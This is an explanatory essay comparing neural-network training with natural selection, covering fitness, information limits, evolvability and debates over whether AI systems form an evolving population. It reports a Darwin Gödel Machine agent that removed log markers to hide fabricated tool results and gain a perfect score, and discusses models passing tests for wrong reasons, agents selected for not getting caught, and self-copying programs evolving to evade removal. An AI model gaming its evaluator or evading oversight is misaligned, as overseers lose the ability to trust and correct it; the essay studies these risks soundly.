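Engineers define a network's loss with a formula and a choice of data, so they can calculate it for any set of weights, whether or not the network is ever copied. Biologists can only estimate an organism's fitness, by counting the offspring of similar organisms. Loss and fitness differ in what they measure and in how much information they provide about what to change.

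### A written standard and a count of offspring

In the one-weight problem, a weight of 2.28 gives a squared error of about 2.1, no matter how well other networks perform. A finch's fitness, however, depends on its competitors. Suppose an island has food for exactly 100 finches. The average finch then leaves one surviving chick in every generation, even if the birds get better at cracking seeds. Average fitness therefore stays flat as the birds improve, unlike a network's loss, which falls. To detect the improvement, a biologist would have to make descendants compete with their ancestors, as Richard Lenski's laboratory does with bacteria by freezing samples and reviving them later.

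Training signals can be relative too. When a model plays a game against a copy of itself, its reward depends on how good the copy is. GRPO compares each answer with the average of the model's answers to the same question, much as relative fitness compares a finch with its population. If every answer passes, the model learns nothing from that question, just as selection has no effect when all finches leave the same number of chicks. An engineer can, however, run the same test on a later model.

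Fitness and loss can even be the same quantity. In the model by Lo and Zhao, the environment favours one action with probability *p*, and a fraction *f* of a lineage chooses it. They show that the growth the lineage loses by not matching the environment is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Now take a language model that gives a probability *f* to a word that actually comes next with probability *p*, where only one other word is possible. Its average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly this amount. With *p* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.5, both the lineage's lost growth and the model's excess loss are 0.193. The match depends on a harsh environment in which the wrong choice leaves no offspring at all, and on the lineages not affecting one another. Where those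 conditions hold, selection favours the behaviour that the usual pretraining loss would favour, although nobody wrote a loss down.

### Whether evolution has a goal

One argument that evolution optimises something rests on a theorem that the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Under this theorem, the part of the change in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. In the simple finch population, where generations do not overlap, the variance has to be divided by average fitness. Fitness was 1.5 for a fifth of the birds and 1 for the rest, so the variance was 0.04 and the average was 1.1. Dividing the variance by the average gives 0.036, which matches the rise in average fitness from 1.1 to 1.136. A variance is never negative, so selection by itself never lowers average fitness. Frank (2009), in *Natural selection maximizes Fisher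 information*, derives the same theorem by treating selection as a process that maximises the information a population captures about its environment.

Some results also allow for chance and mutation. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) discusses "free fitness", a quantity modelled on free energy in physics. Under some assumptions, free fitness increases over time, so evolution maximises the expected logarithm of fitness minus a penalty for moving the population away from the state it would reach without selection. Engineers use a very similar formula when they train a language model to maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model.

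Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that selection causes directly. According to the textbook notes *Chapter 17 Notes*, people have often mistaken it for a prediction about the whole change. In the finch example, when half the birds on the island are greedy, the greedy ones leave 1.0 offspring each and the sparing ones leave 0.7, for an average of 0.85. In the next generation, selection adds 0.026 to average fitness, as the theorem requires. But the share of greedy birds also rises from 50% to 59%, which leaves less food and reduces each bird's offspring by 0.088. Average fitness therefore falls to 0.79, even though every step of the process works in the usual way.

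*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and so has no goals, then considers what evolution's loss function would measure if it had one. It argues that natural selection favours the spread of heritable traits. Some writers instead describe the goal as making as many copies as possible of certain DNA molecules. An animal could easily copy its genome several extra times in every cell, yet organisms generally make no more copies than they need, and human red blood cells discard their nuclei. The essay's view is mostly right, but stretches of DNA that copy themselves within a genome spread without giving the organism any useful trait, an exception the essay notes in a footnote.

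A process can tend to increase a quantity without having it as a goal, just as a marble in a bowl reliably loses potential energy without aiming at anything. The loss that engineers write down is a standard that a network can fail to meet, and they can see the failure and train the network again. If greedy finches spread until the flock starves, selection has not failed by its only standard, because the greedy finches were the fitter type at every step.

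Evolution therefore has an objective only in a limited sense. Under the conditions described earlier, a biologist can write down a function whose value rises as the population evolves, but that function is not an intention that organisms could fulfil or betray. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* does accept the weak conclusion that a process which selects things by some criterion can produce things with goals other than meeting that criterion. This conclusion holds even if natural selection has no goal, because it requires only that selection has a criterion, which it does.

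### How much selection tells a population

Information theory uses bits to measure how much information a signal carries. An outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂*p* bits, so the answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely.

Suppose each generation produces twice as many young as can survive, and selection removes the worse half. At best, this doubles the share of a favoured variant. A variant that starts in one bird in 1,024 then needs ten generations to take over, and the population gains ten bits, or one per generation. In 1961, the geneticist Motoo Kimura arrived at a limit of one bit per generation. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he derived in 1995. He argues that if each pair has *N* offspring, the useful information expressed in a species' bodies and behaviour grows by no more than about log₂(*N*/2)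 bits per generation in the long run. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* also gives a maximum of one bit per generation for a mammalian gene pool.

David MacKay, a physicist, reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of *G* bits, each good or bad, and an organism's fitness is its number of good bits. The population doubles every generation, and only the fitter half survives. He found that the population gains up to roughly one bit per generation when mutation is the only source of variety. When organisms also recombine their genomes, the gain can be on the order of √*G* bits.

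With 10,000 randomly set bits, the average genome has 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of 50. Organisms in the top half of a bell curve average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so removing the bottom half raises the average by 40 good bits. Mating then shuffles the survivors' genomes and restores most of the spread, so the next cull adds more than 30. Without sex, the survivors produce near-copies of themselves, and the spread has to come from mutation. Once three quarters of the bits are good, three in four mutations are harmful, so raising the mutation rate soon removes more good bits than selection can restore.

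Worden objects that MacKay counted good bits without properly defining information. The objection is partly justified, because the first cull raises each bit's chance of being good only from 0.5 to 0.504. By the KL divergence, which Hledík and colleagues use to measure information, that is a gain of about half a bit across all 10,000 bits. But by the time 75% of the bits are good, the gain by the same measure is roughly 40 bits per generation. Sex therefore breaks the one-bit limit under either definition, if the assumptions about fitness hold.

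Worden mainly attacks those assumptions. He calls additive fitness absurd because proteins fold in complicated ways, chains of chemical reactions need every enzyme, and an eye with one vital part missing does not work. He suggests that fitness is at least multiplicative. But that change alone would not affect MacKay's result. If each good bit multiplied fitness by 1.01, the organisms with the most good bits would still be the fittest half, so the cull would remove the same individuals. The result fails when parts are useless except in combination, as in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation without learning. How often that happens is an empirical question, and Hledík and colleagues point out that genetic studies commonly find traits influenced by many genes of small effect. MacKay's figure describes favourable cases, and evolution should be much slower when an adaptation needs many parts to fit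 together.

Hledík and colleagues prove a more general limit that does not depend on additive fitness. They measure the cost of selection in a population as

C = Σ xᵢwᵢ log₂ wᵢ,

where xᵢ is the share of type *i* and wᵢ its relative fitness. In a population of *N* asexual organisms, information cannot grow by more than *NC* bits per generation on average. The limit is twice as high if selection chooses both parents of each offspring. For the original hundred finches, *C* is 0.022 and the limit is 2.2 bits. The population size matters because every birth is a separate draw of a parent, and selection slightly biases each draw.

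The older limits were stricter because they were derived without accounting for chance. If one organism in 1,000 carries a good variant and only its offspring survive, the population gains about ten bits at a selection cost of ten, or about one bit per unit of cost. When selection is very weak and chance decides most outcomes, a population can gain up to *N* bits per unit of cost.

Much of this feedback maintains information the genome already holds. Mammals miscopy roughly one DNA base in a hundred million per generation, and selection has to remove the harmful errors. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), an asexual population can maintain 1/μ genetic sites, where μ is the mutation rate at each site, and a population with free recombination can maintain up to 1/μ². Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 organisms with 1,000 genes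 that were each under very weak selection. Maintaining 88 bits required only 0.0012 bits per generation, because selection slightly biased every gene instead of fixing a few. Stored model weights need no such upkeep, although further training can overwrite what they contain.

### How much an episode tells a model

When a language model trains on a text of 1,000 tokens, it gets 1,000 prediction targets. If it gives each correct token a probability of one in eight, each target carries three bits, for a total of 3,000. In reinforcement learning the model might instead write 1,000 tokens and find out only whether its answer passed a test. If it passes with probability *p*, the result carries on average

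H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is at most one bit, which it reaches when the model passes half the time. If the model passes once in a thousand attempts, the average is 0.011 bits. With 32 attempts at such a task, all of them fail about 97% of the time, and GRPO then has nothing to compare. Karpathy described reinforcement learning to Patel as "sucking supervision through a straw".

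Researchers have used this arithmetic to explain how little training capacity reinforcement learning needs. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab studied LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. On mathematics problems, the smallest possible LoRA learned as well as training that changed every weight. The training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The smallest LoRA had about 3 million adjustable numbers, more than enough to hold that information. The model that Morris and colleagues trained by adjusting only 13 parameters fits this explanation too, since 13 numbers at 16 bits each hold only 208 bits.

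However, not all of a text's 3,000 bits are worth learning. Many of them reflect details that no amount of training makes predictable, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose or a stranger's surname. The single bit from a test, by contrast, records whether the model did what the engineers wanted. Counting bits therefore shows the most a model could learn from a signal, but reveals little about how useful that information is.

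Engineers can also make the feedback denser. *On-Policy Distillation* (Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a method in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model scores every token. The amount of feedback then grows with the length of the answer instead of staying at about one bit.

One episode is better compared with a single life than with a whole generation of finches, which contains many lives. Dividing the limit of Hledík and colleagues by the number of births leaves *C* bits for each selected parent. This is 0.022 bits for the finches and one bit for a cull that removes half of the young, which is also the most that a pass-or-fail attempt can give. By this measure, reinforcement learning with such a test is far closer to natural selection than pretraining is. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) gives a naive estimate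 of at least 49 megabytes, or about 400 million bits, for the useful information that evolution has left in the human genome. Even at one bit per token, the first 0.003% of Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text would supply that many bits.

### Who gets the credit

The amount of feedback is a separate matter from credit assignment, which means working out how much each weight or gene contributed to the result. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the weights change in proportion to

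(R − R̄) Σ ∇ ln p(token),

where *R* is the reward for an answer, R̄ the average reward, and the sum covers all the tokens in the answer. The gradients come from backpropagation and give the exact direction in which each of billions of weights should move to make that answer more likely. The reward supplies only one number, which determines whether to go in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. An update can thus contain billions of different numbers even though the test result carried a single bit.

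Selection has no equivalent of the gradients. When a finch starves, no calculation shows how much its beak, its eyesight or each of its genes contributed to its death. Their effects are separated only statistically, across the population, because good genes turn up more often in birds that breed. So although reinforcement learning and evolution receive similarly little feedback, they use it differently.

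Reinforcement learning that scores only whole answers shares some of evolution's difficulty in assigning credit, in this case to individual tokens. If a model solves the first half of a problem correctly and then makes a mistake, the update makes the correct half less likely too. Over many attempts this error largely averages out, because correct first halves occur more often in answers that pass. In a similar way, a good gene gradually becomes separated from the bad genes it is sometimes inherited with.

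Evolution strategies show that feedback and credit can be separated. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, an evolution strategy reached accuracy similar to GRPO's without backpropagation, so exact credit for every weight evidently mattered less there than one would expect.

### What can evolve and what cannot

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which behaviours evolution could produce in a reasonable time if fitness were its only feedback. *Evolvability* (2009) treats an organism as a function that responds to its circumstances. An organism's performance is the correlation between its responses and the ideal ones, from +1 if it always responds correctly to −1 if it never does. Each generation has a limited number of mutants, and each mutant's performance is estimated from a limited number of experiences. Selection keeps a mutant that is clearly better than the current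 organism or, if there is none, one that is about as good. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class using numbers of generations, mutants and experiences that grow no faster than a polynomial, such as *n*², in the problem's size *n*.

Suppose a cell should make a protein only when chemicals A and B are both present, and that many chemicals are each present half the time, independently. A cell that responds to an irrelevant chemical, C, is right half the time and scores 0. A mutant that requires both A and C is right three quarters of the time and scores 0.5. If a further mutation replaces C with B, the score is 1. Each mutation raises the score noticeably, and Valiant proved that every rule requiring some set of chemicals to be present together can evolve under these conditions.

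Parity functions cannot evolve this way. Suppose the cell should respond when an odd number of chemicals from a particular set are present. A cell that uses the wrong set is right exactly half the time, even if its set differs from the correct one by a single chemical. It scores 0, the same as a cell that responds at random, so selection cannot favor cells whose sets are closer to the correct one.

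In *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008), Vitaly Feldman worked from an earlier version of Valiant's theory and proved that a class of functions can evolve if and only if a computer can learn it efficiently from correlational queries. In such a query, the learner proposes any function and finds out approximately how well it correlates with the correct answers on average, without seeing individual examples. One direction of the proof follows because an organism's performance is itself a correlation, so a learner could use queries to imitate selection. For the other direction, Feldman designed organisms whose mutations carry out the steps of a learning algorithm. A mutant tries a small change in behaviour that corresponds to a query, and its survival or death records the answer in the population's genome. Real mutations do not follow a program of this kind, so the proof shows what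 some scheme of mutation could achieve, not what real populations will achieve.

Feldman's boundary explains why parity is hard to learn from correlations. The squares of a proposed function's correlations with all the parity functions add up to at most 1, so the function can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with at most 100 of them. With 100 chemicals there are about 10³⁰ parity functions, so a query that returns roughly zero rules out almost none of them. A learner that sees individual examples has information that is lost when the examples are averaged. It can treat each example as an equation and find the right set of chemicals by elementary algebra after slightly more than 100 examples.

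Gradient learning mostly falls on evolution's side of this boundary. If *h* is a network's output and *f* the correct answer, the gradient of the average squared error is

2E(h∇h) − 2E(f∇h).

The correct answers appear only in the term E(*f*∇*h*), which is a list of correlations, one for each weight. A computer that calculates the gradient over all possible data with limited precision is therefore making correlational queries, and it cannot efficiently learn large parity functions either. Its advantage over a population, which must test its mutants, is that it gets the correlation for every weight from one backward pass. This advantage doesn't matter in Valiant's theory, which counts any polynomial number of steps as feasible, but in practice a factor of a billion determines whether an engineer can train a network.

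SGD can cross the boundary because it uses individual examples. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in *On the universality of deep learning* (2020) that SGD on one example at a time can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They designed the network in their proof to carry out such an algorithm, much as Feldman designed his organisms, so the result does not imply that ordinary networks learn large parities.

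Valiant's theory also assumes an ideal response that stays fixed while the organisms evolve. In effect, he gives evolution a loss function and asks how much a population could learn from it. The theory applies less well to finches whose best response depends on what other finches do.

### More search against the wrong target

A loss that somebody writes down can be wrong. Lo and Zhao study this case by giving the evaluator in their agent-directed evolution an incorrect target. Search and learning then move the common lineage towards that target, while the environment still determines how many offspring each individual leaves. They prove that the lineage approaches the wrong target exactly as fast as it would the right one, and that producing more variants speeds this up. Performance keeps improving by the evaluator's measure, but the lineage's true loss of growth approaches a fixed amount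 that further search cannot remove.

Suppose again that the best fraction has changed from 0.5 to 0.8, but that the evaluator's target is 0.7. At first the common lineage loses 0.193 in growth per generation. Once it reaches 0.7 it loses only 0.026, so search has helped, though it will never eliminate the remaining loss. If the evaluator's target is 0.3, the lineage ends up losing 0.534, much more than the 0.193 it would have lost without adapting.

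Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system marked certain entries in its logs so that an evaluator could detect when an agent had made up tool results. One descendant agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

Natural selection can correct the population because it does not depend on the evaluator. A rare lineage that still behaves correctly leaves more offspring than the misdirected one and eventually replaces it. The misdirected lineage itself never improves. If one individual in a million belongs to the correct lineage, and the common lineage has already settled at the wrong target, the time until the two are equally common depends on how wrong the target is:

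| Evaluator's target (0.8 is correct) | Growth lost per generation | Generations until the lineages are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.534 | 26 |
| 0.7 | 0.026 | 540 |
| 0.79 | 0.0003 | 45,000 |

Selection thus removes large errors quickly but can leave small ones in place almost indefinitely. Small errors do little harm in this model, but only because harm in the model means lost growth.

The correction also requires that some individuals with the right behaviour exist and keep it. If every AI developer used the same faulty test, no correct lineage would be left to take over. In the model, the behaviour that leaves the most offspring is correct by definition. In a market for AI systems, the corresponding outcomes are how many customers keep using a system and how many successors its developer builds from it. A system that flatters its users might do well on both. Selection on real outcomes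 would then correct a test that failed to predict sales but not one that ignored the harm done by flattery, and it could favour the systems that flatter most.

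## The unit of selection

Fitness is a count of offspring or copies, so we have to specify whose offspring or copies we are counting. The choice was easy for the finches, because a bird that raises more chicks also passes on more copies of its genes. But some traits benefit a gene and harm the bird that carries it, or benefit a bird and harm its flock. The choice is even harder for AI, because the thing that leaves copies could be a file of weights, a design, a product or a whole company.

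### Genes, organisms and groups

Genes, organisms and groups can all meet Lewontin's conditions, so each is a candidate for the unit of selection. Biologists also distinguish what gets copied from what lives or dies. *Life as a Categorical Information-Handling System* defines a replicator as any entity that can produce copies of itself, directly or indirectly, while preserving its structure across generations. Dawkins called the body that carries replicators a vehicle. A finch dies after a few years, and mating breaks up its combination of genes, but copies of a single gene may last for a million years. A group can also be a vehicle if its members thrive or die together.

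The gene-level account, which Dawkins made famous, holds that organisms and groups don't last long enough for selection to preserve them, so biologists should explain a trait by showing how it helped the genes behind it spread. The multilevel account, whose defenders include Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, holds that selection acts on genes within organisms, on organisms within groups and on groups, and that the outcome depends on the balance between these levels. Both sides accept that the levels can conflict. For example, some house mice carry a stretch of DNA that males pass to about 90% of their offspring instead of the usual half. It persists even though males with two copies are sterile or die before birth.

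A hypothetical population consists of two groups of 100 individuals. Cooperators, who help the rest of their group to their own disadvantage, make up 80% of one group and 20% of the other. A generation later, the more cooperative group has grown to 180, of whom 135, or 75%, are cooperators. The other group still has 100 members, of whom 15 are cooperators. The cooperators' share has fallen by five percentage points in each group, but their share of the whole population has risen from 50% to about 54% (150 of 280 individuals).

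Price extended his equation to separate the two effects. If traits do not change between parent and offspring,

Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(Cov(w, z)).

*W* is a group's growth relative to that of the whole population, and *Z* is the group's average trait. The inner covariance uses the relative fitness *w* and trait *z* of the individuals inside one group, and E averages the results over the groups. In the example the whole population grew by a factor of 1.4, so the groups' relative fitnesses are 1.8/1.4 = 1.29 and 1/1.4 = 0.71. Each differs from 1 by 0.286, and each group's share of cooperators differs from the average by 0.3, so the change between groups is 0.286 × 0.3 = 0.086. The change within groups is −0.05, so the overall share of cooperators rises by 0.036.

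A gene-level biologist can ignore the groups. The original 100 cooperators left 150 descendants and the other 100 individuals left 130, an average of 1.5 each against 1.3. The formula used for the finches also gives 0.036 for these averages. Both accounts describe this example equally well, so counting offspring can't settle the dispute. Defenders of the multilevel account object that the averages hide the cause, since a cooperator does worse than its neighbours in either group. Their opponents reply that cooperators did well because most of them lived among other cooperators, as kin selection would predict. This gene-level theory holds that a gene for helping can spread if those who receive the help are likely to carry it too.

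Price's split can also suggest group selection where groups have no effect. Suppose long-beaked finches make up 80% of the birds on one island and 20% on another, and that they leave 1.5 chicks each on both islands while short-beaked birds leave 1. The long-beaked share rises from 50% to 60%. The equation attributes 3.6 of those 10 points to the difference between islands, although no bird's number of chicks depended on which island it lived on. A better test compares individuals of the same type in different groups. Long-beaked finches leave 1.5 chicks on either island, whereas a cooperator leaves about 1.7 offspring in the cooperative group and 0.75 in the other. The same test would show whether an AI company succeeded because its models worked well together or because each one was good.

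The cooperators' gain can't last if the groups stay closed, because their overall share can't exceed their share in the most cooperative group, and that share falls every generation. Groups have to break up and re-form, or found new groups, and the new groups have to differ in their share of cooperators. If everyone mixed and then formed groups of 100 at random, the variance between groups would be about 0.0025 instead of 0.09. The gain between groups would shrink from 8.6 points to about 0.24, far too little to make up for the loss within them. Group selection for cooperation is therefore strong only when something keeps cooperators together, such as living with relatives.

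### Cages of hens

In 1982 the poultry geneticist William Muir began an experiment in which he selected whole cages of hens instead of single birds. He published the results in *Poultry Science* in 1996. Hens that share a cage on egg farms peck one another, sometimes to death, and many farmers trim their beaks to prevent it. A breeder who picks the best individual layers may be picking hens that do well by attacking their cage mates. Muir housed the daughters of each cock together, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected each cage as a whole according to how its hens performed.

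Between the second generation and the fourth, the share of hens that died within a year fell from 68% to 8.8%, close to the 9.1% among unselected hens that each lived alone. Yearly eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Most of that rise came from longer survival, which went from an average of 169 days to 348. The laying rate also rose, from 52 eggs per hundred days to 68.

Muir's method removed the within-group term from Price's equation. He selected or rejected each cage of hens as a whole, so a bully gained no breeding advantage over her victims. Because the cage mates were sisters or half-sisters, kin selection describes the result just as well. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The unselected hens lived alone, so there is no measure of how much mortality in shared cages would have changed anyway between those years. The comparison also did not include a line that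 Muir bred by choosing single hens. In later tests in shared cages, however, mortality was far higher in a commercial strain bred for individual performance than in Muir's line.

The experiment is good evidence that a population can respond quickly to selection on groups. It provides little evidence about how often groups compete this sharply in nature, where nobody removes the advantage that individuals gain by bullying others.

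### Candidates in gradient training

Ordinary gradient training changes one network that has no rival lineages, so it has nothing like Muir's cages. If there is a unit of selection, it must be something inside the network or outside the single training run.

Inside a network, researchers use the word circuit for a set of weights that together carry out part of a task. Several circuits may contribute to the same answer. Consider two, each a chain of two equal weights, whose outputs add up. In such a chain, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the circuit's strength *s*, the product of its weights, grows at the rate

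ds/dt = kces.

Here *e* is the remaining error, *c* is the size of the signal entering the circuit, and *k* is a constant that depends on the learning rate. A strong circuit grows faster than a weak one, much as a large population adds more members than a small one. The circuits also compete, because the growth of either one reduces the error that drives both. Suppose the signal is 2 in one circuit and 1 in the other, both start with a strength of 0.001, and the correct output is 1. The circuit with the larger signal supplies two thirds of the output at the start and 98% by the time the error is gone.

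Something similar happens in trained networks. A small network learning modular arithmetic often memorises its examples first and acquires a general method much later. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma and colleagues proposed that the circuit for the general method can produce the same output as the memorising circuit with smaller weights. Engineers often shrink all weights slightly at every training step, which would favour the general circuit.

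Competing circuits therefore vary and grow at unequal rates, but they persist and change without producing offspring that could resemble them. The gradient also changes the connections within each circuit as it grows, and circuits can share weights, so it is often unclear where one ends and another begins. Erden and Faltings contrast gradient descent, which adds no new variation, with the immune system. Immune cells that recognise an invader multiply, their descendants mutate, and those that fit the invader better multiply again. These cells meet Lewontin's conditions inside a single body.

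Engineers may also train the same network several times from different random starting weights, each set determined by a number called the seed, and keep the best result. Suppose the scores of twenty runs average 70, with a standard deviation of 2. The best run will typically score about 73.7. But if the engineers then train twenty networks from new seeds, the average will again be about 70, because the new networks inherit nothing from the best one. Reusing its seed with the same code and data only reproduces the same network. Choosing among seeds therefore lacks heredity, unless the engineers build the next networks from the best network's weights, as they do in population-based training.

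Architectures come much closer to meeting the conditions. Researchers publish their designs, others copy them with changes, and those that work well leave more successors. Most of today's language models use a modified form of the transformer, a design from 2017. The design is the replicator, and the trained networks are its vehicles, because their performance influences whether people copy it. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler's view that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and not on whole systems that face pressure to survive. Drexler is right about architectures and procedures, but parameters undergo selection only when someone compares several versions of them. Whole systems can also undergo selection if a developer bases new products on the ones that sold best.

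Engineers sometimes train several networks as a team and give every member the same reward. Suppose each of two agents can give up 1 point so that its partner receives 3. If each agent's reward is its own score, training makes giving rarer, because the giver loses a point. If both agents receive the team's total, each gift adds 2 to both rewards, and giving becomes more common. As in Muir's cages, no member can gain by harming the others. But the engineers produced this result by changing the reward for a single team, so no group selection took place. The team becomes a unit of selection if the engineers train many teams and copy the members of the best ones together.

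### Whether AI systems form a population

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, treats whole AI systems as the unit of selection and applies Lewontin's conditions to them. He expects variation because companies, armies and individuals will adapt systems to their own purposes. Heredity, which he calls retention, requires only that new systems resemble earlier ones. Developers can produce this resemblance by copying weights, imitating a rival's system, or even training from scratch with an architecture and data that worked before. Fitness differs because developers copy and improve some systems and abandon others.

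He then argues that such selection favours selfish systems, by which he means systems that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company instructs its agent never to break the law, and another instructs its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and competitors will copy it. Hendrycks concludes that it is not enough for some developers to build altruistic systems, because less scrupulous ones will outcompete them.

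Cooperation evolves in nature, so Hendrycks has to explain why it would not protect people from AI systems. In lecture slides also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he goes through the usual mechanisms. Kin selection would not help, because AI systems have little information in common with humans. Reciprocity requires both sides to have something to offer, and he expects that humans will stop having anything to offer. Group selection might make AI systems cooperate with one another while excluding people. These are good reasons not to rely on natural mechanisms of cooperation, but they do not show that selection will work against kindness to humans, because people may choose systems for that trait.

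A population can meet Lewontin's conditions without producing anything selfish, as one of Hendrycks's own examples shows. He describes web browsers as an evolving population in which Internet Explorer died out and Microsoft based its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome. This population had variation, retention and unequal success, but the browser that spread was one that users found faster and more secure.

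In their reply, *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that these conditions are too weak to support the conclusion. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development is far from the typical Darwinian case on many of them. Engineers introduce large changes at once, borrow ideas from unrelated systems and, above all, choose what to copy with some understanding of the consequences.

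Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, which they define by who controls reproduction. Breeders have made many dog breeds gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive animals from reproducing. That process satisfies Lewontin's conditions as fully as the evolution of wolves does. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. They do not claim that domestication makes a system safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

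Deception is the harder problem for their argument. A system that understood the selection process could behave well during tests and selfishly otherwise. They answer that a system with a motive to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it is meant to explain. But selection can favour a misleading appearance without any motive. Rice farmers who weed by hand have selected for barnyard grass that looks like rice, because they pulled up the grass they recognised and missed the rest. The farmers controlled which plants survived, yet got the opposite of what they wanted. Developers who discard models that fail a test may likewise select for models that pass it for the wrong reasons.

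### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels describe two scenarios that differ much as domesticated and feral animals do. In a "breeder" scenario, humans set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect ecosystems to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple systems. Parasites that no one had designed have already evolved in Tierra, a program in which small pieces of self-copying code compete for memory and processor time. Szathmáry's institute, in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, adds that an organism does not need intelligence to manipulate a more intelligent one, as the rabies virus does with mammals.

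In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes at length their objections to the comparison with domestication. They argue that breeding cattle for milk and maize for large cobs does not make either harder to control, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might make them harder to control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. This is a weak counterexample because a chess program can only choose moves, while developers now select agents for their ability to write software and operate computers.

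The two sides also disagree about models whose weights anyone can download. Müller and colleagues think that selection by countless users, hobbyists and competitors resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry points out that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, and that breeders with different tastes pull a species in different directions. He is right that having many choosers does not make selection blind. But his point about tastes applies only to traits on which tastes differ. If every user keeps the systems that are hardest to stop using, selection will make all the systems harder to stop using.

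The disagreement matters most for systems that escape control. Müller and colleagues warn that unless control is perfect, attempts to remove such systems will select for the ability to evade removal, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that self-copying programs multiply fourfold between weekly sweeps, and that each sweep deletes 90% of the ordinary programs but only 50% of a variant that is harder to find. The number of ordinary programs then falls by 60% each week, while the number of variants doubles. Starting from 1,000 ordinary programs and one copy of the variant, after five weeks there are about 10 ordinary programs and 32 copies of the variant. If the sweeps deleted 80% of the variant instead, its numbers would fall by 20% each week. Imperfect control can therefore be enough, provided that it deletes even the most evasive variant faster than the variant multiplies.

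In a July 2026 exchange in PNAS, Boudry argued that this danger was further away than the paper suggested. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding itself can go wrong because developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour. That makes rare failures hard to detect. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 sessions, a test of 10,000 sessions has a 90% chance of missing it, while ten million sessions with customers would include about a hundred such events. Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders also worked for millennia without understanding what happened inside their animals. That is true, but a model with an unexpected flaw can harm people in many places at once, which a vicious dog can't do.

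### Humans and AI as one individual

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers another possible unit of selection, made up of humans and AI together. Several times in the history of life, things that once reproduced separately have become parts of a larger individual. Single cells formed animals, and two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell from which animals and plants descend. The parts came to depend on reproducing together, so selection acted on the whole. Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg asked in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) whether growing dependence between people and AI could lead to another such transition. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes AI's influence on people's choice of partner, career and education as an early sign of one.

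*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes three ways this might happen. AI systems might remain lasting infrastructure that does not reproduce but affects which people have more children. They might become independent lineages that form partnerships with humans, as the ancestors of the complex cell did with each other. Or each child might receive a system derived from those its parents used, along with the information accumulated in them, so that families and their AI would pass on traits together. Rainey classes today's language models as infrastructure because they accumulate changes through retraining but do not have offspring.

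Hochberg warns that humans might not end up in charge of the combined individual. When two microbes merged into the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. He thinks such a transformation would not necessarily be a threat, since many earlier transitions reduced the autonomy of the parts and produced stable, more complex organisms.

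The idea is coherent, but inheritance through families would be difficult in practice because a human generation takes 25 years or more, and companies now replace their models within months. Little of the parents' system would survive to make one family's AI resemble its ancestors more than it resembled other families' AIs. Rainey's example of businesses avoids this problem. If a firm's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy the system into new firms, which would recruit people and resemble the old one. Competition between firms could then select for particular combinations of staff and software without waiting for a new human generation.

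### What today's systems meet

Whether present systems count as an evolving population depends on how much one requires of heredity. Hendrycks accepts any resemblance between successive systems, whereas Rainey looks for parents and offspring. By Hendrycks's standard, commercial models already meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. They do not reproduce on their own, and people still make the choices that matter most:

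| | Heritable differences | Unequal copying | What decides which ones leave copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial models | Yes, through reused designs, data and sometimes weights | Yes | Developers, guided by tests and sales |
| Downloadable models and their fine-tuned versions | Yes, through the weights | Yes | Many separate users and companies |
| Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, through their code | Yes | Mainly scores on tests that people chose |
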